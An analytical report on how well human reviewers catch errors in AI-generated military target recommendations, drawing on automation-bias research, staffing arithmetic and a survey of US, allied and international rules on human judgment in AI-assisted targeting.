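The published results of Air Force experiments with AI don't include the number of bad recommendations the crews caught, which a reviewer needs to know. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). At 30 seconds each, one person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 solutions. In practice, a crew will read only the few at the top, so the ranking will have ruled out nearly all the options before anyone reviews them.

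A trial in May 2026 linked a tool that identified objects, one that matched them with forces, and one that wrote plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), a captain who took part said the team could do five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Linking tools also compounds their errors. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86 percent of the time. The Air Force was still analyzing the trial's data. In the latest trial, described in ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers also collected data on the crews' workload. Future trials could measure how well crews catch errors, with little extra effort, if the organizers mixed known bad plans with good ones and counted how many the crews rejected.

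### Why people miss machine errors

Psychologists first studied automation bias in flight simulators. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it did much worse than those who relied on their instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The instruments still gave the right information, but students with the aid had largely stopped checking them.

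*Automation* compared the same events with and without an aid and found that the aid itself caused the errors of omission, so general laziness doesn't explain them. People with the aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked. They came to depend on it because it was useful most of the time.

Good software also makes errors rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for an object. People missed the object 7 percent of the time when it was in half the images, and 30 percent of the time when it was in 1 percent of them. People who seldom find anything become less willing to report a find and answer "nothing there" sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they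 also look at fewer objects in each image.

For a targeting reviewer, the rare object is the wrong nomination. If Wolfe's miss rates applied, 1,000 nominations would give these results:

| Share of nominations that are wrong | Wrong nominations | Reviewer misses | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Better software still leads to fewer wrong approvals, even though reviewers get worse at finding the errors that remain. The danger is that a command will underestimate how many errors its reviewers miss. If it had tested them on files of which half were wrong, it would expect them to miss fewer than one of those ten errors, but they would actually miss three.

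Even trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They also face rarer targets than Wolfe's participants did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites reported miss rates as high as 30 percent among radiologists and 95 percent among baggage screeners. Rarity isn't the only cause of these misses, because tumors can be faint and smugglers hide weapons.

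### What makes reviewers better or worse

#### Time pressure

Researchers know surprisingly little about the effect of time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Wolfe's team found that making people answer more slowly didn't help them spot rare objects. Extra time probably does little for reviewers unless they use it to open another source instead of looking longer at the same screen.

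#### Workload

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs in simulated cases, using a computer that warned of mistakes. The students accepted false warnings in 66 percent of simple cases, 54 percent of simple cases with an interruption and 52 percent of complex ones. People therefore defer to software even on easy work. The experiment didn't test a workload like a targeting cell's, with hundreds of items in a twelve-hour shift.

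#### Training

In a later simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias. The lesson reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because people can learn to doubt a warning they see, but when the system fails to give one, nothing on the screen prompts them to look for a problem.

Trained professionals also sometimes miss machine errors. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and that radiologists misread mammograms when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

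#### Displayed confidence

The West Point study found that cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-adjusted trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible because it usually makes a system more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with accuracy, so the people who paid attention to it were the easiest to mislead. A military that trains staff to rely on confidence labels should make sure the labels are true.

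#### Explanations

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations of AI output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that get users to verify the answer themselves work better. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as "the mast is visible in the 13:48 image", rather than only making the conclusion sound reasonable.

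How a machine delivers advice seems to matter less than the advice itself. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, people reversed their answers 68 or 69 percent of the time when the advice came from talking robots and 65 percent of the time when it came from a plain text box.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants in all three experiments on military decisions did this, and many still abandoned right answers. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether judging first helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of healthy meal planning in which steps that forced people to think for themselves reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request.

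Apart from any psychological benefit, judging first leaves a record. If a reviewer marked a truck as civilian at 10:02 and approved it as a launcher at 10:03, an investigator can see that the machine's recommendation changed the reviewer's mind and ask what new evidence justified the change. Without the earlier answer, the file shows only that the reviewer agreed with the machine.

Another remedy is to plant errors. Airport scanners add fake weapons to images of real bags, to test screeners and keep them expecting to find something. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's team tried to reduce misses of rare objects. The only one that worked was short bursts in which the object appeared often and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. These are a serious problem in medicine or at an airport,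 but in targeting they put valid targets on hold, which is often worth accepting to catch more errors.

Planted cases don't always work better than other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers found, over double screening. That result compares two safeguards, so it doesn't show that planting is useless. Planted errors also let a command measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Adding a second reader doesn't allow this on its own, because errors that both people miss stay hidden.

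Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from automation and to miss events it hadn't flagged. In Wolfe's experiments, searching in pairs also failed to solve the problem of people missing rare objects. In both cases the two people worked together, so they could influence each other, and each could assume that the other was checking. A second reviewer who works alone, without knowing what the first reviewer or the machine concluded, should do better. If two people each miss 30 percent of errors and their misses are independent, they will both miss only 9 percent. The case for separate review rests mostly on this arithmetic, however, since neither of those experiments tested it.

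Making people responsible for the result can also help. *Check the box!* reports that holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in flight simulations. Holding them responsible for speed would presumably have the opposite effect, so what a command measures and rewards may matter as much as its training.

### Rejecting good advice

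People also reject correct machine outputs. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and misidentified the plane. A rule requiring crews always to trust their own judgment over the computer's would not have prevented the shootdown.

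Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That comparison is doubtful because the rejection figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and the design gave AI advice in four out of nine, or about 524. The published total is 516 trials, which would be nearly every round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The study is therefore better evidence about accepting wrong advice than about rejecting correct advice.

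What people say about AI is an even weaker guide to whether they catch its errors. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often said they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. People may well be more suspicious of moral advice than of help with identifying an object. But they can also be unaware of how much advice has influenced them, so a survey in which analysts say they always check the software is weak evidence that they do.

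Machine help improves results when it is used well. In the prescribing experiment, correct computer warnings cut missed errors by 38 to 47 percent compared with no computer help, while faulty support increased them by 25 to 33 percent. At those rates, support that is right more than about half the time reduces missed errors overall. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had done badly during practice made better use of AI corrections the more they knew about AI, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

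A person and a machine together usually perform somewhere between the person alone and the machine alone, according to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. This implies that adding a person may make the results worse when the machine is better than the person. For example, if software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 nominations, and a reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones, the reviewer stops 30 errors but also turns down 95 valid targets. The total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 115.

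But not all the mistakes in that total are equally serious. Wrong approvals fall from 50 to 20, and staff can look again at most of the 95 valid targets. A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks, such as that the army sold those trucks to a farmer last year. The reviewer and the software together can then do better than either alone, which is another reason to give reviewers sources that the software didn't use.

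### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, making quick decisions that had no consequences. Real analysts know their subject, can ask for another image, and have to live with their mistakes. These differences should make them better at catching errors, and the cadets' results suggest the same.

Other differences make the real task harder. AI advice in the military experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable. A targeting cell would stop using software that bad, so its reviewers have to find much rarer errors after hours of correct output. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Analysts also face pressure from commanders who want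 targets, which none of these experiments reproduced.

The errors also differ in kind. The cadets' easier rounds always contained enough information for the right answer, whereas at Minab the file itself was wrong. Miss rates from picture tests don't cover errors that a reviewer can find only by looking outside the file.

It is reasonable to expect similar weaknesses in target analysts, since pilots in simulators, doctors, radiologists and security screeners have all shown them, but the percentages from these studies can't be assumed to apply. To support a claim that analysts catch 90 percent of the software's errors, an official would need to test those analysts on that software, with errors about as rare as they are in daily work. If 1 percent of nominations are errors, a test that includes 100 errors requires 10,000 files, which is probably one reason nobody has published such a figure.

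## What current rules say about AI recommendations

Suppose software recommends a warehouse as a target, an officer looks at the recommendation for 20 seconds and approves it, and an aircraft hits the warehouse with an ordinary guided bomb. The general duty to verify a target applies, as it does to any strike. But the rules written for military AI would rarely help an inspector decide whether those 20 seconds were enough. Some cover only weapons, not software that recommends targets. Most of the others require a person to decide but don't specify how long the person must take, what evidence they must see, or whether any of it must come from outside the software.

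### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It was first issued in 2012, and the latest public version is from January 2023. It binds the Defense Department but is not a law, so the Secretary of Defense can change it. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

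Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. American officials have deliberately kept it flexible, arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The warehouse strike doesn't fit this definition, because one person approved the target and another released the bomb. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, such a weapon may point out or rank possible targets for its operator, so the directive covers recommendation software built into a weapon. It generally doesn't cover a planning system such as Maven, which recommends targets for many different weapons. The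 directive could therefore cover an algorithm in a missile launcher but not the same algorithm in a headquarters.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed June 5, set a 90-day deadline of September 3 and required a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording protects commanders' authority over AI systems but doesn't require commanders to check the systems' output. According to MeriTalk, the memorandum separately ordered a policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days.

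No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. Small Wars Journal reports that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth to ask how the update would protect Americans from autonomous weapons, and argued that it would increase the risk to civilians. The department has changed other targeting guidance without announcing it, so an investigator should ask the Pentagon which version was in force on the day of a strike.

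### Guidance for targeting staff

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers AI recommendations, but it is unpublished and advisory. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, it says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...", and an appendix adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but doesn't supply any.

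Elsewhere the doctrine points toward less human involvement. It says a person initiates each action in current practice, but describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says AI will corroborate information by comparing data from several platforms. That could expose contradictions that a busy analyst would miss, but agreement between platforms that share a source would not be independent confirmation. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". A reviewer would need to know whether those include adding a building to a list of 1,000 recommended targets.

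The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is a plan to adopt AI quickly, including AI agents for battle management. On January 9, Hegseth ordered a policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Under this policy, reviewers can't count on a vendor's contract to limit how staff use the models, so any limit beyond the law has to come from the military's own rules.

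The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), issued on June 8, does not mention AI and has no rule for reviewing what a machine recommends. The instruction is mandatory for airmen who do targeting work in flying wings and similar units. It does call for targeting automation to be compatible with the rest of the joint force, and it counts the organizations that maintain targeting software as part of the Air Force's targeting enterprise.

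The Air Force instruction sets no minimum standard for the officer who accepts a machine's target nomination, although it sets specific requirements for other targeting tasks. Analysts who measure target coordinates must stay proficient by measuring practice points. Analysts who estimate collateral damage must complete an accredited course and pass a comprehensive evaluation. If a unit changes the weapon that a higher headquarters chose for a target, it must send the change to the officer with engagement authority for validation before the mission.

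The instruction's reference list also cites the September 2024 edition of the joint targeting doctrine, although the Pentagon had approved a new edition, which added a chapter on AI, two months before the instruction came out. Unit staff who followed the references would have been reading the edition without that chapter.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

The defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy, deals with AI mostly through institutions and purchasing in its fiscal year 2026 version. The provisions that the Institute for Law & AI highlights include a steering committee on future AI, a framework for assessing AI models, security requirements for buying them, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Judging by their subjects, none would settle whether an officer had reviewed the warehouse properly.

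Both versions of the 2027 act would go further. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee print from May 2026, would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The updated policies would have to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for target development. They would therefore cover the warehouse recommendation. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

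Section 1513 is mostly a list of topics. The Pentagon would have to sort systems by risk, set requirements for approval and human intervention, make decisions traceable, and train people in proportion to the danger. Either a strict or a loose policy could meet these requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House draft failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. The most useful part for a legislator's staff may be the twice-yearly reports required until the end of 2032, which would have to list the systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

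Section 1512 of the same print is meant to get new AI models onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include a registry of each model's version history and performance, which an investigator could use to identify the model behind a bad nomination. Thirty days is very little time to learn how a new model fails on targeting work, so a command could sensibly wait longer before using it for that.

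The Senate committee's version is more detailed. Liang reports that it would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law and require systems to allow human supervision and intervention. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection. An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If staff reported every wrong recommendation they caught as a near miss, Congress would begin to get figures that no military now publishes. However, the testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

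On the central question, the Senate text reuses the old phrase. It would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Putting the phrase into law would stop a future Secretary from dropping it but would not clarify what it means.

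#### The AI Guardrails Act and its rivals

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI to spy on Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. But the bill text quoted by Responsible Statecraft bars such killing only "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", which may not require a person to authorize each strike. The ban also concerns autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't apply to an AI recommendation that an officer approves.

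Shortly before the Senate committee met in June, Slotkin expected her bill to go into the base text of the 2027 act, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee's text contains bans in the same three areas, though Liang traces most of its language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Slotkin's bill has not become law.

According to The Debrief, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set safety requirements for AI that identifies, recommends or ranks targets, and would require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each engagement. Its official title refers only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the bill may not cover a separate planning system.

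The most specific proposal came from the House in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defense would be exempt. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal use of AI-enabled weapons. Because of the "or", a force could comply through general oversight without anyone approving the individual target.

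The five-year rule sets a minimum, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. Analysts had put the building in the database long before the war, and Maven reportedly recommended it from that record. If "AI-generated" means that the software found the target, the rule wouldn't have applied. If it did apply, a commander could have cited the database entry as the non-AI source, since people had made it. The rule also needs to require that the source contain a recent observation of how people use the site, and that the software did not rely on the same source.

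#### Where the bills stand

The House passed its 2027 act on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version stalled on July 14 after a vote to take it up failed, and both bills expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress hasn't finished by then, according to Greenberg Traurig. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. If the negotiations fail, the stand-alone bills will also expire on January 3. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee in January, so the proposals would probably return.

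### Allied and international texts

Most allied and international texts cover military AI in general and not only weapons. They are correspondingly broad.

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for using AI, which they kept in their revised 2024 strategy. The principles cover lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, the ability to intervene in a system, and the reduction of bias. They apply to programs that rank targets as well as to drones. They require clear human responsibility, but naming a person on an approval form could meet that requirement even if the person had read nothing.

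Britain has turned its principles into internal rules. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, sets requirements for AI throughout the armed forces, including decision support. Teams must assess the ethical risks of a system, and riskier systems need approval at a higher level. Each major part of the ministry also has a senior officer responsible for AI. An inspector should therefore have a risk assessment to request and a person to question. But the approval covers the system and its intended use, so it doesn't show that anyone properly reviewed a particular target.

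The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing weak review. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it isn't binding. It explicitly covers decision-support systems and calls for governments to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Training alone is a modest safeguard, since in the simulator studies it helped people reject bad advice but didn't help them notice what the machine had missed.

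In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which is separate from its resolutions on autonomous weapons. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. A further resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks among governments for 2026. Neither resolution is binding or sets a standard for reviewing a target.

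Governments have also negotiated at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present endorsed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has given decision-support systems more attention than most governments. It wants them to support human judgment, not replace it, especially where lives are at risk. It argues that the law makes people responsible for identifying targets and weighing civilian harm, so a commander can't hand those assessments to software. Users therefore need to understand a system's limits and be able to check its output against other information. The ICRC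 also warns about speed, because forces have often protected civilians by slowing down and watching for longer. A military loses that benefit if it uses faster software only to strike faster. Spending some of the saved time on checking could make it more careful than before.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab strike, argues that militaries should not base targeting decisions "solely" on AI recommendations. That minimum is too easy to meet, because an officer who glances at a map before approving a target would technically satisfy it.

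### What the rules leave open

| Instrument | Status | Covers AI recommendations? | What it asks of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding in the Pentagon | Only inside weapon systems | "Appropriate" judgment |
| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Advisory, unpublished | Yes | Caution about over-reliance |
| Air Force instruction (June 2026) | Binding in the Air Force | Doesn't mention AI | Nothing specific to AI |
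| 2027 act, House text | Bill | Yes | Pentagon to decide |
| 2027 act, Senate text | Bill | Apparently | "Appropriate" judgment |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Bill | Yes, if "AI-generated" | A check against a non-AI source |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | Clear human responsibility |
| JSP 936 | Binding in the British ministry | Yes | Depends on the system's risk |
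| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Yes | Training against automation bias |

Only one of these nine, a bill, sets a minimum for the evidence behind an individual target, and none sets a minimum time. The check against a non-AI source is also the only one that addresses independence, and it does so only partly.

Commands may have stricter rules that the public can't see, because rules of engagement and local procedures are often classified. One of them could well require confirmation from a second sensor for every target a machine nominates. An investigator should ask for the document that defined "appropriate" judgment for the headquarters involved at the time. If nobody wrote one, each officer had to decide what the word meant, and it will be very hard to show that any of them fell short.

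### Commanders' discretion or fixed minimums

The argument for leaving review to commanders is that conditions differ too much for one rule. A missile launcher in an empty desert and a man in an apartment block need different checks. The commander on the spot knows which sensors and analysts are available, and bears the legal responsibility. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to the Arms Control Association. A rule that slowed every decision equally would lose some of that advantage where civilians faced little risk.

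Fixed rules also go out of date. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favors oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. This is a serious concern when models change several times a year, because a law could end up requiring staff to confirm a machine's identification with a less accurate human one.

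One argument for minimum review standards is that, without them, the commander who wants more targets also judges whether the staff reviewed them properly. Before the Iran war, senior officers reportedly approved target lists despite warnings about old data because they were in a hurry. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Reviewers can't be relied on to notice this, because people are poor judges of how much a machine has influenced them.

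Clark's description of the older process gives another reason to set a written minimum for independent review. Planning used to involve many people with different expertise, who checked one another's work as they went along. Nobody needed a rule requiring independent review, because the size of the staff more or less guaranteed some. When software does the work of several planners, those checks disappear without anyone having decided to remove them. A written minimum would restore part of the review that the larger staff provided.

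The second case is stronger, provided that the minimum sets a standard for evidence rather than time. A two-minute minimum would need few staff, since one officer could meet it for the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day in a little over 11 hours. But an officer can spend two minutes looking at the same screen and learn nothing. Requiring one recent observation that the software didn't use would force the officer to look somewhere else, and an inspector could later confirm that the officer had done so. Commanders could still decide how much more to require for each kind of target.

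The House bill's five-year limit partly answers the objection about outdated rules. Congress would need data to decide what to do when the five years end, so the law should also require the Pentagon to record how often the second source contradicted the software and which was right. If the software was nearly always right, lawmakers could relax the rule with some confidence.

A minimum standard for AI recommendations needs an exception for emergencies. The Air Force instruction offers a workable model, since it marks many of its requirements with a code showing which level of command can waive them. A low level of command could waive the minimum for troops under fire, while a planned strike on a building in a town would require a waiver from a high level. Each waiver would record who granted it and why, which would give an inspector more to check than the word "appropriate" does.

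## Setting the level of human review for AI recommendations

Before a command decides how carefully people should check a machine's nominations, it has to work out how many they can check. Suppose it has 20 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes

A team with 240 reviewer-hours a day has 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations, or 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the team can do 480 a day. At 1,000 nominations a day, the command has to delay the other 520, drop them or approve them without a proper review.

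Even 480 is optimistic, because reviewers also have to eat, brief the next shift and write up their reasons. If these tasks take a quarter of each shift, the number falls to 360. Even if reviewers spent their whole shift reviewing, giving all 1,000 nominations a half-hour review would take 42 reviewers, and 5,000 would take 209.

Daily totals also don't show when nominations arrive in a rush. About ten of the 20 reviewers are working at any moment, and together they finish 20 reviews an hour. If 100 nominations arrive at six in the morning, the last one waits about five hours. A warehouse will still be there, but a launcher probably won't, so delaying the review of a mobile target usually has the same effect as dropping the nomination.

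Public debate tends to use a cruder calculation. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* divides 24 hours by the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran and gets about 86 seconds per decision. Feldstein gave the CFR audience a figure of about 70 seconds. Both figures hold only if decisions were made one after another. Ten people working in parallel would have had ten times as long for each decision, and staff could have reviewed many of the targets years earlier, since they came from existing lists. The figures are a fair warning about pace, but an investigator needs the number of reviewers and their logs to find out how long anyone looked at a target.

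### What a second look is worth

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors lets 10 through. If a second reviewer is just as good and works independently, they catch 8 of those and leave 2. A second reviewer who only repeats the first one's work uses staff time but leaves all 10.

A second reviewer may catch no new errors even if they are careful and willing to disagree with the first. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are plain to anyone who reads the file carefully, and the other 10 are in files that look perfect, as the record of the school in Minab may have. Every careful reader will catch the same 40 and miss the same 10, so although each catches 80 percent of the errors, further readings find nothing new. The second reviewer needs different evidence, such as a fresh image, more than separation from the first reviewer.

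Two full reviews of everything would also halve the team's capacity to 240. A command that is short of reviewers is more likely to go the other way and shorten the review. Suppose a full review catches 80 percent of errors, a 14.4-minute review catches 60 percent, the errors are spread evenly, and reviewers never reject a good target by mistake:

| What the command does with 1,000 nominations | Approved | Wrong ones approved |
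|---|---|---|
| Fully reviews 480 and waves 520 through | 981 | 31 |
| Gives all 1,000 a 14.4-minute review | 970 | 20 |
| Fully reviews 480 and holds 520 | 461 | 5 |

Approving the excess recommendations without review is the worst choice for accuracy. A shorter review of every recommendation would be more accurate if it caught more than 38 percent of errors. Holding the excess is by far the safest choice, but it results in fewer than half as many approved targets. A commander may reasonably find that unacceptable and ask for more reviewers. The commander should also know that approving the other 520 without review means approving 26 wrong targets, or one in 20.

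### Whether machines should face a different standard

#### The same standard for every nomination

A mistaken strike does the same harm to a family whether a person or a program nominated their house as a target, and the law requires the same certainty in both cases. These are reasons to ask for a single review standard.

Shanahan supports part of this argument and thinks people sometimes hold machines to a higher standard. He told the CFR audience that only data can settle what the standard should be, and that human bias worries him as much as overreliance on machines. The human record is poor. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, cited an analysis which found that misidentification caused roughly half of the American-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Work used this to argue that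 AI could eventually save lives. The analysis is a good reason to review human nominations strictly too, though it doesn't show that software would have identified those people correctly.

Using a single review standard for all targets also avoids disputes over whether a person or a machine nominated a particular target. A rule that covered only machine nominations would make such disputes likely in a case like the Minab school.

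#### Stricter review for machines

People who want stricter review reply that AI nominations can need more checking than human ones to reach the same certainty. A model can repeat one mistake across a whole country, nominations arrive faster, and reviewers tend to defer to them. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

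A machine's mistakes can also be harder to learn from. War on the Rocks points out that investigators reviewing the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software arrived at a nomination, investigators can't do the same, and the command can't fix what went wrong.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows another difficulty. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his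 claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but identifying who was in it was harder, and nobody can have had long to do that in the middle of a raid. If the software had also missed the vehicle, nobody would have had to identify the occupants. Better detection therefore gives reviewers more work, and a command that adds the software without adding reviewers makes its position worse.

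The statistical evidence is weaker than this case. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) gives Airwars' figures for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Documented civilian deaths | at least 25 | at least 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third. But in the same period the United States declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could explain the rise, and the totals don't separate the strikes that Maven assisted from the rest, so they can't show that the software made strikes more dangerous. They are some evidence against the claim that adding the software makes strikes safer regardless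 of what else a command does.

#### Lighter review where machines do better

The argument for lighter review often starts with self-driving cars. Albergotti and Feldstein both observe that these cars appear to be much safer than human drivers overall, yet the public judges them far more harshly. If software compares old and new satellite images better than a tired analyst does, having the analyst repeat the comparison takes time that could go to a harder question. Feldstein still expects the double standard to persist in war, because people dislike giving machines full control.

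War on the Rocks argues that overseeing AI at the pace of time-critical targeting will almost certainly mean trusting the technology more than governments are now comfortable with, though it does not call for less oversight. The guardrails could change as AI improves.

The comparison with cars breaks down over evidence. A car company soon learns about a crash, but a force may never learn that it hit the wrong house. Proof that the software is better has to come from deliberate checking, and the amount needed is easy to work out. If a program gets *n* representative cases right in a row, a command can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent once

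0.99^*n* is below 0.05

which takes about 300 cases. Showing an error rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The cases must resemble the ones the program will meet, someone must find out the truth about each without relying on the program, and the count starts again when a new model arrives.

Reviewing 300 cases at an hour each would take one reviewer only 25 twelve-hour shifts. A command could well collect that many for one narrow task, such as recognizing missile launchers in open desert. The result would not justify any conclusion about recommendations to target men in apartment blocks.

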